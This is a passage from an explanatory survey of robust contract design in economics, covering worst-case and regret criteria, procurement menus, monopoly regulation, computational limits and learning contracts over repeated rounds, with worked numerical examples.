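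The reverse is not true, since a contract can do well on average but badly with particular types. In the example with the random cost factor, a half share earns the principal only 0.5 of a possible 3.7 if the factor is 1. The average can also be poor when types differ in more than their cost per unit of effort. *Bayesian Agency* constructs cases in which the best contract earns more than the best share by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of types.

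### Why a share can be both the safest contract and a poor one

A linear contract can have the highest guarantee and still earn only a small fraction of the attainable profit, because the maxmin criterion compares its guarantee only with those of other contracts. The gap of n instead compares a linear contract's profit with that of the best contract for a single type that the principal knows completely.

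Suppose the principal knows only the costs and average outputs in the table, and that output can be anything from 0 to 1,000. The highest profit she can guarantee is then 1, which she gets by paying nothing. The bonus of 996.3 earns her 3.7 if every action produces exactly its average. But the free action might produce 1,000 one time in a thousand and nothing otherwise. If every other action still produces exactly its average, the agent will choose the free action, because it gives him an expected bonus of almost 1, while producing 1,000 reliably would leave him nothing after costs. The principal then earns less than 0.004 on average.

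The principal secures at least 27 percent of the attainable profit by paying nothing, whatever the distributions are, because she then always earns 1 and no contract can earn more than 3.7. If she offers the bonus, she earns all of the attainable profit in one case and less than half a percent of it in another.

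## How should a buyer or regulator deal with a supplier whose costs are unknown?

A buyer (the principal) who orders a ship knows what she will receive, but not how cheaply the shipyard (the agent) could build it. She can audit the shipyard's accounts and base its pay on what it spent, but a large bill may mean either that the job was difficult or that the shipyard made no effort to save money. The shipyard's underlying costs are its type, and in this problem they matter more than its hidden effort.

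### Innate cost and effort

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole set out the standard model in 1986. A supplier knows his innate cost x, which is what the job would cost if he made no effort to economise. Effort reduces the cost by y, and the accounts show only the difference, x − y. The supplier also bears a disutility from effort, which does not appear in the accounts.

Suppose the supplier's innate cost, x, lies between 1,000 and 1,100, and reducing it by y takes effort worth y²/100. The net saving, y − y²/100, is largest at y = 50, where it equals 25. A buyer who knew x would pay x − 25, which covers the reduced cost of x − 50 and effort worth 25.

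A buyer who does not know x could reimburse whatever the supplier spends. The supplier would then make no effort to cut costs, and she would pay 1,050 on average if all innate costs were equally likely. With a fixed price, he would save the full 50, because he would keep every unit he saved. But she would have to pay 1,075 to be sure that every supplier accepted, which is 25 more than the average under reimbursement.

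The best contract for a known prior combines the two methods. If all innate costs are equally likely, the buyer should get a supplier with innate cost x to reduce it by 50 − (x − 1,000), or by nothing if x is above 1,050. To get more effort from a supplier, she has to let him keep more of what he saves. Any supplier with a lower innate cost can then reach the same final cost with less effort and receive the same payment. The higher x is, the more possible suppliers have lower costs, so she asks for less effort.

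The buyer can carry out this plan with a long menu of contracts that reimburse different fractions of the supplier's costs. Her average payment falls by 4.2, to 1,045.8. Chu and Sappington (2007), in *Simple Cost-Sharing Contracts*, give a formula for priors under which the innate cost is at most x with probability ((x − x₀)/Δ)^δ. Here x₀ is the lowest possible cost, Δ is the width of the range, and a higher δ makes high costs more likely. If k is the largest net saving and the disutility is y²/(4k), the best reduction is

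2k − (x − x₀)/δ,

or nothing once this falls below zero. To write the menu, the buyer therefore needs to know both the distribution of innate costs and the disutility of effort.

### A fixed price or reimbursement

*Simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement and regulation* (Rogerson, 2003) studies a much shorter menu that lets the supplier choose between a fixed price and full reimbursement. In the example, the buyer's best fixed price is 1,000. Suppliers with innate costs up to 1,025 accept it, because they can cut their bills by 50 with effort worth 25. The others choose reimbursement. The buyer saves 3.1 on average compared with reimbursing everyone, which is three-quarters of what she would save with the best menu.

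According to Chu and Sappington, Rogerson showed that the two-item menu secures at least three-quarters of the optimal gain when all innate costs are equally likely. The share is higher when the buyer is less uncertain. In the example, it would be 86 percent if the range of innate costs were 25 wide instead of 100.

The menu can do much worse if high costs are more likely than low ones. Suppose innate costs run from 1,000 to 1,200 and δ is 4, so only one supplier in 16 has an innate cost below 1,100. The best fixed price is then 1,075. Only these suppliers accept it, and the buyer overpays those whose innate costs are below 1,075. The menu secures 19 percent of the optimal gain. For wide ranges, the fraction is (δ + 2)/2^(δ+1), which approaches zero as δ grows. An and Zhang (2018), in *Simple menus of cost‐based contracts with monotone optimal effort*, find that the menu can also perform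 very poorly if the optimal effort rises with the supplier's cost and only some suppliers make any effort.

Chu and Sappington improve the menu by replacing the fixed price with a lump sum plus a fraction of the supplier's costs. With δ = 4, the buyer should reimburse two-thirds of costs under this option. Nearly half of suppliers choose it, and each reduces his cost by 17. The new menu secures 80 percent of the optimal gain, and Chu and Sappington prove that it secures more than 2/e, or about 73 percent, for every δ and every range. In their simulations with bell-shaped priors, it also secured more than 73 percent.

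All these percentages are relative to the savings from the best menu for the prior, which may themselves be small. In the first example, that menu saves 4.2, while a buyer who knew the innate cost would save 25.

### When the disutility of effort is unknown

The buyer may have reasonable estimates of innate costs from earlier projects but little idea of how hard it is for a supplier to reduce them. Garrett (2014), in *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement*, proves that letting the supplier choose between a fixed price and cost reimbursement minimises the buyer's highest expected payment across the supplier's possible attitudes to effort. The buyer still averages over innate costs and takes the worst case only over these attitudes.

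The first example shows how the menu can have this property. Suppose the buyer knows only that effort can save at least 25, net of its disutility. Whatever form the disutility takes, a supplier with an innate cost of up to 1,025 will accept a fixed price of 1,000. If effort saves more than 25, suppliers with higher innate costs will accept this price too, and the buyer will pay each of them 1,000 instead of reimbursing a larger amount. Her average saving is therefore at least 3.1.

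To see why she cannot guarantee more, suppose each unit of cost reduction takes effort worth 0.95, up to a reduction of 500. The largest net saving is again 25. But if she asks a supplier for any effort at all, a supplier whose innate cost is lower by 1 can save himself effort worth 0.95 by imitating him. Asking for a little effort creates as much rent per unit of innate cost as asking for a lot, so she gains nothing from intermediate effort levels. The best contract for this disutility saves her only 3.3. As the effort per unit rises towards 1 and the net saving stays at 25, her best saving falls towards 3.1. (This requires ever larger cost reductions. If effort could remove only part of the cost, she could guarantee slightly more.)

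Cost sharing does not give the buyer the same protection. When all innate costs between 1,000 and 1,100 are equally likely and the disutility is y²/100, the best cost-sharing option pays 677.8 plus a third of costs. The menu that contains it saves the buyer 3.7 on average compared with reimbursing everyone. But if each unit of cost reduction takes effort worth 0.95, a supplier who keeps only two-thirds of what he saves makes no effort. Suppliers with innate costs below 1,017 still choose this option because it pays them more than they spend, and the buyer pays 0.9 more on average than if she reimbursed everyone. A fixed price avoids this problem because the supplier keeps the whole saving, so he makes any cost reduction that is worth the effort.

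Garrett notes that other schemes sometimes have the same worst-case payment as the simple menu. He shows that none of them dominates it, meaning that none has an expected payment at least as low for every possible preference and lower for some. But the fixed price depends on the prior over innate costs, so a buyer without a prior would not know what price to set.

### Regulating a monopolist

A regulator of a monopoly may know neither the firm's costs nor its customers' demand. In *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, Yingni Guo and Eran Shmaya let both take almost any form. The regulator knows only the most that any consumer would pay, say 100. She observes the firm's price p and the fraction q of potential consumers it serves, and she taxes or subsidises the firm to set its revenue for each combination of p and q. She values an outcome as consumers' surplus plus α times the firm's profit, where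 α is between 0 and 1.

The maxmin criterion does not help her. Consumers may value the product at less than it costs to make, so her worst-case payoff is zero or less under any policy. Guo and Shmaya argue that she should try instead to protect the surplus where there is some to protect, and they use the regret criterion. If she knew everything, she would have the firm produce the efficient quantity for a revenue that just covered its costs, which would give consumers the entire surplus. Her regret is therefore

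lost surplus + (1 − α) × profit.

A price cap of k can cause regret in two ways. If all consumers would pay 100 and production costs nothing, the firm charges k and makes a profit of k, so her regret is (1 − α)k. If it instead has a fixed cost of k, it may not produce at all, and her regret is the lost surplus of 100 − k. The two are equal when

k = 100/(2 − α).

No other policy can avoid this conflict, because every policy has some highest revenue k that the firm can earn, and the same two markets then cause at least as much regret. If α is zero, the best cap and the largest regret are both 50. The regulator then needs no taxes or subsidies, although she could use both.

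A firm with a price cap may not serve everyone willing to pay the capped price. If all consumers would pay 100 and serving a fraction q costs 50q², a firm with a cap of 50 serves only half of them. Guo and Shmaya show that this problem does not arise if average cost falls with output, as it does in many regulated industries.

When α is positive, the regulator may also have to subsidise production, because a monopolist that charges high prices serves too few consumers. If she knew the demand curve and cared only about total surplus (α = 1), she could pay the firm what its product was worth to consumers. Without knowing the curve, she knows only that if a fraction q of consumers buy at price p, the product is worth between pq and 100q to them. The firm may leave out consumers it should serve if she pays too little, or produce units that cost more than they are worth if she pays too much.

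The optimal policy gives the firm the smaller of two amounts:

100q/(2 − α) and pq + s.

The regulator caps the firm's revenue per unit and limits its total subsidy to s. If the firm's price is below the revenue cap, the regulator pays it the difference on each unit until the total subsidy reaches s. Guo and Shmaya's formulas give the following values.

| Weight on profit (α) | Highest revenue per unit | Cap on total subsidy | Largest regret |
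|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | No subsidy needed | 50 |
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.75 | 80 | 25.1 | 25.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 20.6 | 20.6 |

Suppose α is 1, production costs nothing, and 36.8 percent of consumers would pay 100. The others would pay too little for the firm to raise its revenue by serving any of them. Without regulation, the firm serves only the first group, and the lost surplus is 36.8, the largest loss an unregulated firm can cause. Under the policy in the table, the firm receives 100 per unit until its subsidy reaches 20.6. With this subsidy, it serves at least 57 percent of consumers, and the lost surplus falls to 20.4 or less.

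The subsidy cap also limits overproduction. If a firm covers its costs with sales revenue and a subsidy of at most 20.6, those costs can exceed the product's value to consumers by at most 20.6. When α is above 1/2, the regulator has to balance the loss from overproduction against the loss from underproduction, and the largest regret is higher than the two markets above imply. At lower values, the conflict between limiting profit and encouraging production determines the largest regret.

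The policy depends heavily on the highest value the regulator considers possible. If she raises it from 100 to 200, every cap in the table doubles. A cap based on a few consumers who might pay very high prices could be too loose to matter to everyone else.

Knowing the demand curve simplifies the policy. Pavan explains in *Robust Contract Design* that the regulator then pays the firm a fixed fraction, again 1/(2 − α), of what its output is worth to consumers. The lecture also describes a similar result by Bergemann, Heumann and Morris for a buyer who uses the ratio criterion. The buyer values q units at q^σ/σ, with σ between 0 and 1, and does not know the supplier's constant cost per unit. She should pay him a fraction σ of this value, which guarantees her σ^(σ/(1−σ)) of the efficient surplus. If σ is 1/2, she pays half the value and secures half the surplus, as Hurwicz and Shapiro's landlord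 does with a half share of the crop. The guarantee falls towards 1/e as σ approaches 1.

### When the buyer knows only the average cost

If the buyer knows only the average cost and follows the maxmin criterion, her profit must rise at a constant rate as the supplier's cost falls, as it did for the task worth 1. Carrasco and colleagues show that when each additional unit is worth less to her than the last, this requirement determines how much she buys from each supplier.

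The buyer in the first section values q units at 10q − q²/2. Suppose she knows only that the supplier's cost per unit is between 0 and 10 and averages 5. The last column below shows what she would order under their solution for this kind of problem. The third column shows what she would order if she believed that all costs were equally likely.

| Cost per unit | Efficient order | Order if all costs are equally likely | Order if only the average is known |
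|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 0.4 |

If the buyer knows only the average cost, she buys nothing from suppliers with costs above 7.4, and her profit rises by 2.7 for each unit the cost is below that. This guarantees her an average profit of at least 6.4. She loses no money on the suppliers she excludes, and because the average is fixed, more high-cost suppliers would mean more low-cost ones too. Carrasco and colleagues show that excluding some suppliers is always optimal in their setting, even where a buyer with a prior would deal with everyone.

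They also find larger distortions, as they define them, than in standard Bayesian models. Whether an individual order is smaller depends on the prior used for comparison. In this example, the buyer orders less from the cheapest suppliers than she would if she thought all costs equally likely, but more from those with costs of 5 or 7. If all costs really are equally likely, she earns 7.3 on average with the robust menu and 8.3 with the Bayesian one. But she earns nothing with the Bayesian menu if every supplier's cost is exactly 5, even though the average cost is the same.

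For Laffont and Tirole's problem, Carrasco and colleagues conclude that the buyer should reimburse the least efficient suppliers in full and never offer a fixed price. Their buyer does not know how common each innate cost is, so strong incentives are risky because they leave large rents to low-cost suppliers. Garrett's menu does include a fixed price, which lets some suppliers keep everything they save. This can protect his buyer, who does not know how suppliers respond to incentives.

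Knowing the average is only one example of partial knowledge. *Robust Contracting in General Contract Spaces* (Backhoff-Veraguas, Beissner and Horst, 2020) proves that an optimal menu exists for very general sets of possible type distributions, but does not derive its form for every case.

### Using a prior to choose among worst-case contracts

Suppose the buyer knows that the supplier's cost per unit is between 2 and 4. She can guarantee herself a payoff of 18 by offering 24 for 6 units, which even a supplier with the highest cost accepts. She can also guarantee 18 by ordering the efficient quantity from each type of supplier, from 6 to 8 units, and paying the rents this requires. Many other menus have the same guarantee, so she cannot choose among them by the maxmin criterion alone.

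Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2026), in *Robust Procurement*, use a prior to choose among the menus that tie for the highest guarantee. The designer picks the one that earns the most on average under her best estimate of costs and demand. They have in mind an expert whose proposals need approval from a more cautious authority, such as a regulator or a senior manager. A buyer who does not fully trust her own estimates could use the same procedure.

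The most the buyer can guarantee herself is the surplus from an efficient purchase when the supplier's cost is the highest possible and the good's value is the lowest possible, because she may face exactly that case. A menu belongs on the shortlist if it leaves the costliest supplier no profit and, when the good has its lowest value, gives the buyer at least this surplus from every supplier. Such a menu must therefore have her buy the efficient quantity from the costliest supplier and at least as much from every other supplier.

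If only costs are uncertain, the best menu on the shortlist is the Bayesian menu with a minimum order. In the example, a buyer who believes all costs between 2 and 4 are equally likely would order 12 − 2θ units from a supplier with cost θ. The guarantee requires an order of at least 6, so she raises every smaller order to 6.

| Cost per unit | Bayesian menu | Buyer's profit | Shortlist menu | Buyer's profit |
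|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 units for 28 | 20 | 8 units for 29 | 19 |
| 3 | 6 units for 23 | 19 | 6 units for 24 | 18 |
| 4 | 4 units for 16 | 16 | 6 units for 24 | 18 |

Under the Bayesian menu, the buyer orders little from high-cost suppliers to limit the rents of low-cost ones. This is not worthwhile if high-cost suppliers turn out to be more common than she expected. With the larger minimum order, she pays every supplier with a cost below 3 an extra 1 for the same quantity. If all costs are equally likely, she earns 18.33 on average with the shortlist menu and 18.67 with the Bayesian menu. The shortlist menu therefore lowers her average earnings by a third of a unit but raises her guarantee from 16 to 18.

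The shortlist makes the buyer's prior matter less, but she still uses it to decide how much to buy from low-cost suppliers. Pavan also describes an approach by Kambhampati in which the buyer treats each cost as infinitely more likely than any lower one and uses lower costs only to break ties. She then orders the efficient quantity from everyone. If the possible costs are 2 and 4, she earns 20 from the low-cost supplier and 18 from the other. But if the possible costs are 0.1 apart, a supplier with a cost of 2 keeps almost everything above the guarantee as rent, and she earns only 18.1 from him, compared with 19 under the shortlist menu.

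The buyer may also overestimate the value of the good. Suppose she still expects it to be 10q − q²/2 but fears it could be as low as 9q − q²/2. The guarantee falls to 12.5 and the minimum order to 5. Adding this minimum to the Bayesian menu is no longer enough, because she would earn only 11.75 from a supplier with a cost of 2 if the value is low. She also has to order less from some suppliers whose orders are above the minimum. The best menu on the shortlist caps the largest order at about 7.3 units and cuts most other orders above the minimum by just under 0.2.

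Mishra and colleagues find that, in general, the buyer cuts orders from suppliers with intermediate costs. The cuts start just above the cost at which the Bayesian menu with a minimum order would leave her worst off if the value were low. Cutting these orders also reduces the rents of all cheaper suppliers, so she can often leave the orders from the cheapest ones unchanged. In the example, the supplier with a cost of 2 would leave her worst off, so the cuts begin with him. The minimum order may still require her to buy more from high-cost suppliers than she would under the Bayesian menu.

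If the supplier sells to consumers in a market, a regulator can set his price instead of his quantity, and consumers then buy less if they value the good less. The best price on the shortlist is the supplier's cost plus the Bayesian markup, capped at the highest possible cost. It gives the same guarantee as the best quantity rule without cutting orders as a precaution. But when demand is as strong as expected, the cap makes high-cost suppliers sell more than the minimum order under the quantity rule. In the example, they sell 6 units instead of 5, while the Bayesian menu would have the highest-cost supplier sell only 4.

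For a designer who trusts her model completely, price regulation is always at least as good as quantity regulation. Mishra and colleagues show that, with the shortlist, quantity regulation is better if the Bayesian markups are large compared with the uncertainty about demand, and price regulation is better if they are small. In the example, the designer expects 18.6 from the quantity rule and 18.3 from the price rule, so she should regulate the quantity even though she has to reduce some orders to get the rule approved.

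## Can such contracts be computed, or learned from repeated dealings?

The contracts in the last few sections came from short calculations about agents with a few actions. With many actions and types, a principal needs an algorithm, and there may be no fast one. Bernasconi and colleagues prove that finding the single contract with the lowest regret is APX-hard. This usually means that for some constant factor, such as 1.01, no fast algorithm can always get within that factor of the best answer unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. Bernasconi and colleagues say their result rules out every constant factor, which is a stronger claim.

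As with a prior, the problem is hard because there are many ways to assign actions to types, and here the uncertainty set may contain infinitely many types.

### Approximating the contract with the lowest regret

Bernasconi and colleagues give a method with three steps:

1. Pick finitely many cost vectors so that every vector in the uncertainty set is within ε of one of them, in every cost. Mathematicians call this an ε-cover.
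2. Find the contract with the lowest regret against these vectors alone.
3. Give the agent a share √(2ε) of the margin that this contract leaves the principal.

The last step protects the principal against types that fall between the vectors in the cover, just as sharing the margin protected a contract fitted to one type. With it, she earns at most 2√(2ε) less from any type than the original contract earned from the nearest vector in the cover. Bernasconi and colleagues conclude that her regret exceeds the lowest possible by at most this amount. But V can also differ by up to 2√(2ε) between a type and its nearest vector, so 4√(2ε) is the safer bound.

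Suppose ε is 0.00125, in units where no outcome is worth more than 1. The agent then gets 5 percent of the margin, and the principal's regret is within 0.2 of the lowest possible. If types differ only by a factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies every cost, a cover needs 400 vectors. If four costs each vary independently between 0 and 1, it needs 400⁴, or about 26 billion. So the cover is small when one number describes the type, but otherwise only when the agent has few actions.

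The running time of the second step depends on what the principal is willing to offer. For menus of lotteries, it is polynomial in the number of vectors, because the menu she needs is short and she can treat each probability times its payment as a single unknown instead of guessing the agent's choices.

For single contracts, lotteries and menus without lotteries, the method instead tries every possible pattern of choices. With five actions and 400 vectors, the number of patterns for even a single contract has 280 digits. (If types differ only in one cost multiplier, about 1.1 billion patterns remain, because types with lower costs never choose cheaper actions than types with higher costs.) The running time for these contracts is polynomial only if the size of the cover is fixed, which limits the accuracy the principal can ask for.

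### Agents who respond only approximately

An agent may not choose the action that pays him most, perhaps because he misreads the contract. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that he may take any action whose payoff to him is less than δ below his best, and that he picks the one that is worst for the principal. In the running example with δ = 5, the principal has to make working worth 5 more to him than idling, so she pays 30 on average and keeps 70. When the agent has more actions, she can again limit the loss by giving him a share of her margin.

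Bacchiocchi and colleagues show that the principal can compute the best contract for such an agent in polynomial time. She first guesses the agent's best action and, among the actions he might take, the one that is worst for her. Every other action must then either leave the agent at least δ worse off than his best action does, or leave the principal at least as well off as her worst one does.

With 20 actions, there are about a million ways to pick a condition for each action. But each condition only sets an upper limit on the action's average payment, so she can always use the looser limit. The second limit is looser for actions whose surplus is above some cutoff, and the first is looser for the rest, so she only needs to sort the actions by surplus and try each possible position of the cutoff. This takes 20 × 20 × 21 = 8,400 linear programs across all the guesses.

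This shortcut relies on the payment being a transfer from one party to the other. In a general commitment problem, called a Stackelberg game, one party commits to a strategy and the other responds. For example, a security force might announce its patrols before a thief chooses a target. No payment links their payoffs, so the two conditions need not limit the same quantity. Bacchiocchi and colleagues cite a proof that even approximating the best commitment is NP-hard in this general setting.

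The same algorithm can help a principal who is slightly unsure of the agent's costs. In the example with outcomes worth 0, 1 or 7, if each of her cost estimates may be off by up to 0.05, the agent always chooses an action whose payoff to him, by her estimates, is within 0.1 of his best. For δ = 0.1, the algorithm gives a bonus of 3.3 for the outcome worth 7, which leaves her 3.25, compared with 3.15 from sharing her margin and a guaranteed 2.95 from the best share of output. This contract aims at a high guarantee, so it may not have the lowest regret.

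### Regret over many rounds

A principal who hires repeatedly can try different contracts and keep the ones that work. Researchers also measure her performance here by regret, but in this setting the word means the total profit she loses over T rounds compared with using the best fixed contract throughout. This benchmark is lower than V, which assumes she knows each agent's type. In the example of the task worth 1, if all costs are equally likely, the best fixed payment earns 0.25 per round and knowing each cost would earn 0.5, so a principal with no regret in this sense could still be missing half of the attainable profit.

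In *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026) study a principal who knows only what each outcome is worth. Each round, she faces a new agent drawn from a distribution she does not know. She offers payments between 0 and 1 and sees the outcome, but not the agent's type or action. With m possible outcomes, the unavoidable loss over T rounds grows like T^(m/(m+1)), up to logarithmic factors. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows only how the loss scales.

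| Rounds | Total loss, m = 2 | Loss per round, m = 2 | Total loss, m = 5 | Loss per round, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 316 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.10 |

Halving the average loss takes 8 times as many rounds with two outcomes and 64 times as many with five. A platform that grades work on five levels instead of pass or fail can write better contracts, but it may need far longer to find them.

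The exponent depends on how many payments the principal has to learn. Adding the same amount to every payment does not change the agent's choice, so only m − 1 differences matter. A grid with spacing ε over these differences has about 1/ε^(m−1) points. The principal loses about ε per round because of the spacing, and about √(KT) in total from testing K points. These losses balance when ε is T^(−1/(m+1)), which gives the rate above.

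An ordinary grid of contracts could fail because profit jumps wherever the agent changes his action, and the best contract may lie right beside a jump. Suppose there are two outcomes, and let x be the bonus for success and q the chance of success it produces. Ai and colleagues build their grid on x + q, which jumps whenever q does. Since a higher bonus never lowers q, two contracts with similar values of x + q must have similar bonuses and similar chances of success, so they earn similar profits.

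The principal does not know the probability of success, q, but she can still adjust the bonus, x, to bring x + q close to a target. After each round, she adds the bonus to the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). She lowers the bonus if the sum is above the target and raises it if the sum is below. The adjustments shrink as she gains experience. She runs a separate search for each target and spends more rounds on the targets that have earned her the most.

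No method can achieve a better rate in every case. Ai and colleagues construct agents who differ from a baseline agent only in the cost of one action, and this difference changes behaviour only within a small region of contracts. There are about 1/ε^(m−1) such regions, and the principal learns nothing about a region until she tries a contract inside it. These examples need only one type with finitely many actions, so the problem is hard even without variety among agents. Ai and colleagues also identify an error in an earlier proof by Zhu and colleagues. The error affects cases with more than two outcomes.

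The principal can learn faster if she considers only contracts that pay the agent a fixed share of output. Dütting and colleagues report that she can learn the best share with a total loss of order T^(2/3) over T rounds, however many outcomes there are. But the best share may earn her less than the best contract of any form, however long she learns.

### Learning a single cost

The principal can also learn faster if she already knows more. In *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, the agent either works or does not, and the principal knows everything except the number that multiplies his costs. Over T rounds, her unavoidable loss is of order T^(2/3) if a different agent may arrive in each round, in any order, but only about √T if she always faces the same type. For a million rounds, that is roughly 10,000 compared with 1,000. Neither rate depends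 on the number of outcomes.

The first rate is possible because, under every useful contract, agents work only if their cost is at or below some cutoff. The principal can compute the cheapest contract for each cutoff, so the cutoff is the only number she has to learn. She then tries a list of these contracts, spaced so that the average payment to a working agent rises by equal steps.

If the agent's type (his cost of working) is fixed, the principal can find it by repeatedly halving the range of possible costs. Suppose his cost is between 10 and 40, and he succeeds half the time if he works and one time in ten if he does not. To test whether his cost is at most 25, she offers a bonus of 62.5 per success for 40 rounds. If she sees more than 12 successes, she concludes that he is working and that his cost is therefore at most 25. She is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Five such tests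 narrow the range from a width of 30 to less than 1.

If the agent's work barely changes the outcomes, each test takes longer, but the principal loses less per round when he is idle. The algorithm runs no tests if the difference in outcomes is too small to matter over T rounds. Since her final estimate is never exact, the principal also gives the agent a small share of her margin in every remaining round.

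### Exploring before the second contract

These methods tolerate poor results in early rounds. Liu (2022), in *Robust Contracts with Exploration*, asks what a principal should do if she follows the maxmin criterion even while she learns. She hires two agents in turn and, as in Carroll's model, knows only some of the actions they can take. After the first agent works, she sees his action and its cost to him, but cannot write either into a contract. Liu acknowledges that this is a strong assumption.

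What the principal can learn depends on how the two agents' technologies are related. If they are unrelated, she learns nothing about the second agent from the first agent's choice, and she offers Carroll's share both times. In the running example, this guarantees her 25 from each agent, or 50 in total.

If the second agent can do everything the first could, and possibly more, the principal can add the first agent's chosen action to the list of known actions. The principal then solves Carroll's problem again with this longer list. Liu proves that linear contracts are best in both periods. If only one action is known at the start, the agent's share in the first period should be higher than it would be in a single-period contract.

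In the running example, if both periods count equally, the principal does best by offering the first agent a share of about 55 percent, which guarantees her 61.1 in total. In the worst case, the first agent produces 67.4 at a cost of 7.2, and the principal keeps 30.6. She then offers the second agent 33 percent, which guarantees her another 30.6. Offering the first agent half would guarantee her 60.4 in total, so most of the gain comes from adjusting the second contract.

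If both agents have exactly the same technology, she can also infer that no available action would have paid the first agent more. After a nonlinear first contract, her best second one may then be nonlinear too. It might be the same contract again, or that contract plus a share of her margin. Liu proves that she still does best to begin with a linear contract, and the best second contract is then linear as well. (If she knows several actions at the start, the proof needs an extra condition on their costs.)

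### When learning can replace a robust contract

Learning works best for a principal who hires many similar agents, each for a short time, such as a platform that gives every task to a new worker. It cannot help with a one-off contract, and over a few rounds the principal may lose more from learning than they gain.

In the example of the agent whose cost is between 10 and 40, a bonus of 100 makes every type work and earns the principal 50 per round. If his cost is 30, she earns about 3,600 less over the 200 rounds of testing than that bonus would have earned her. She can then lower the bonus to about 77 and earn 11.7 more per round than with the bonus of 100, so she is ahead only after about 500 rounds. If she stops after two tests, she is ahead after 195 rounds but gains only 9.4 per round from then on. If his cost is 40, she never recovers what she lost on the tests.

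An agent who expects further contracts may also behave differently to get better terms. Suppose his cost is 20. If he stays idle throughout the first test, he gives up 200 in total, but the principal concludes that his cost is above 25. Even if he responds honestly to every later test, she ends up offering a bonus of about 65 instead of 51, which is worth 7 per round to him for as long as the relationship lasts.

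The principal can limit such manipulation if the agent is impatient, meaning that he values future pay less than present pay. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) gives a method whose loss stays small in that case. One part of the bound on this loss becomes more than ten times larger if the agent values pay in the next round at 0.99 of pay in the current one instead of 0.9, so the guarantee is weak when the agent is very patient.

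Competition among agents can also help. In *Repeated Contracting with Multiple Non-Myopic Agents*, Collina, Gupta and Roth (2024) let the principal choose among several forward-looking agents in each round, using a selection rule that favours those with better results. In equilibrium, her average profit approaches what she would have earned by guaranteeing the best agent the job in every round, even allowing for how that guarantee would have changed his behaviour. The method takes the contract as given, so she must still decide which one to offer.

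Some agents learn from experience which actions benefit them most, rather than planning ahead. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (2024) finds that, when the only outcomes are success and failure, the principal does best by offering such an agent a share of output for a while and then nothing. The agent keeps working for some time after the pay stops, gradually moving to actions that take less effort. Both parties can end up better off than under the best fixed contract, so that contract is no longer the right benchmark.

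Camara, Hartline and Johnsen (2020), in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent*, warn that an early mistake by the principal can change an agent's behaviour permanently. No method can guarantee her a small loss unless she assumes something about how he behaves. In their solution, she adjusts her policy to events that both parties observe, such as whether a new drug works, and ignores how the agent has responded, so he has no reason to manipulate her. But these events never reveal the agent's costs, and a principal who ignores his responses learns nothing about those costs, so she still needs a contract that works for every type.

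## What does robustness cost, and when is the worst case a sensible guide?

A principal who protects herself against every type earns less when the agent turns out to be the one she expected. The table shows her average profit in the running example if the agent has only the known action, if he also has a free action that reliably produces 10, 30 or 60, and in the worst case.

| Contract | Known action only | With a free 10 | With a free 30 | With a free 60 | Guarantee |
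|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% share | 75 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 45 | 0 |
| 30% share | 70 | 70 | 21 | 42 | 11.7 |
| 40% share | 60 | 60 | 60 | 36 | 22.5 |
| 50% share | 50 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 25 |
| 30% or 50%, by coin toss | 60 | 60 | 35.5 | 36 | 30 |
| Best lottery | 38.2 | 38.2 | 38.2 | 38.5 | 38.2 |

A 25 percent share only just covers the agent's cost of taking the known action, so he switches to any free action that produces something, such as one that produces 10. A larger share leaves him a profit on the known action, which he would lose by switching. At 30 percent, he turns down every free action that produces less than 16.7. This limit rises to 37.5 at 40 percent and 50 at 50 percent.

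If the agent has only the known action, raising his share from 25 to 50 percent does not change what he does and only transfers 25 from the principal to him. The first increases add the most to her guarantee relative to their cost. Going from 25 to 30 percent costs her 5 and raises the guarantee by 11.7, while going from 40 to 50 percent costs her 10 and raises it by only 2.5. Beyond about 35 percent, each additional unit of profit she gives up adds less than one unit to the guarantee.

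The price depends on how costly the known action is. If it has expected output E and cost c, the principal could earn E − c with no unknown actions to fear. By offering the maxmin share instead, she gives up a fraction

f = √c/(√E + √c)

of that profit, and her guarantee is a fraction 1 − 2f of it. In the running example, she gives up a third to guarantee a third. With a cost of 4, she gives up a sixth to guarantee two-thirds. With a cost of 64, she gives up four-ninths to guarantee only a ninth, so robustness is a poor bargain when the work is barely worth doing.

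Kambhampati and colleagues derived the best lottery, which earns the principal about 38 from every agent in the table. Unlike a larger share, the lottery wastes some of the surplus. An agent with only the known action stays idle about 30 percent of the time, so the average surplus falls from 75 to about 53, and he gets 14 of that.

For a principal who thinks unknown actions are unlikely, the coin toss between 30 and 50 percent is a better compromise than a fixed 40 percent share. Both earn her 60 if there are no unknown actions, but the coin toss guarantees her 30 instead of 22.5, provided that the agent's technology does not depend on the toss.

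### How plausible is the worst case?

The half share is the best single contract under the maxmin criterion, but the 40 percent share earns the principal more from each of the four agents in the table. With an agent who has one free action, the half share earns more only if that action produces between 37.5 and 50, because the agent would then take it under the 40 percent share but refuse it under the half share.

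Suppose all outputs in that range are equally likely, and agents without such an action stick to the known one. The half share then earns about 24 more if the agent has the action and 10 less if he does not. It is better on average only if the agent has more than about a 30 percent chance of having the action.

Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, illustrate the objection with two mechanisms, or sets of rules. One always earns the designer 1. The other earns 2 in every case except one, in which it earns nothing. The maxmin criterion selects the first, even if the bad case is far-fetched. They propose using the criterion to find candidate mechanisms, and then examining the cases each candidate guards against. If those cases are plausible, they count in the candidate's favour. Otherwise, the designer can remove them from the uncertainty set and solve the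 problem again.

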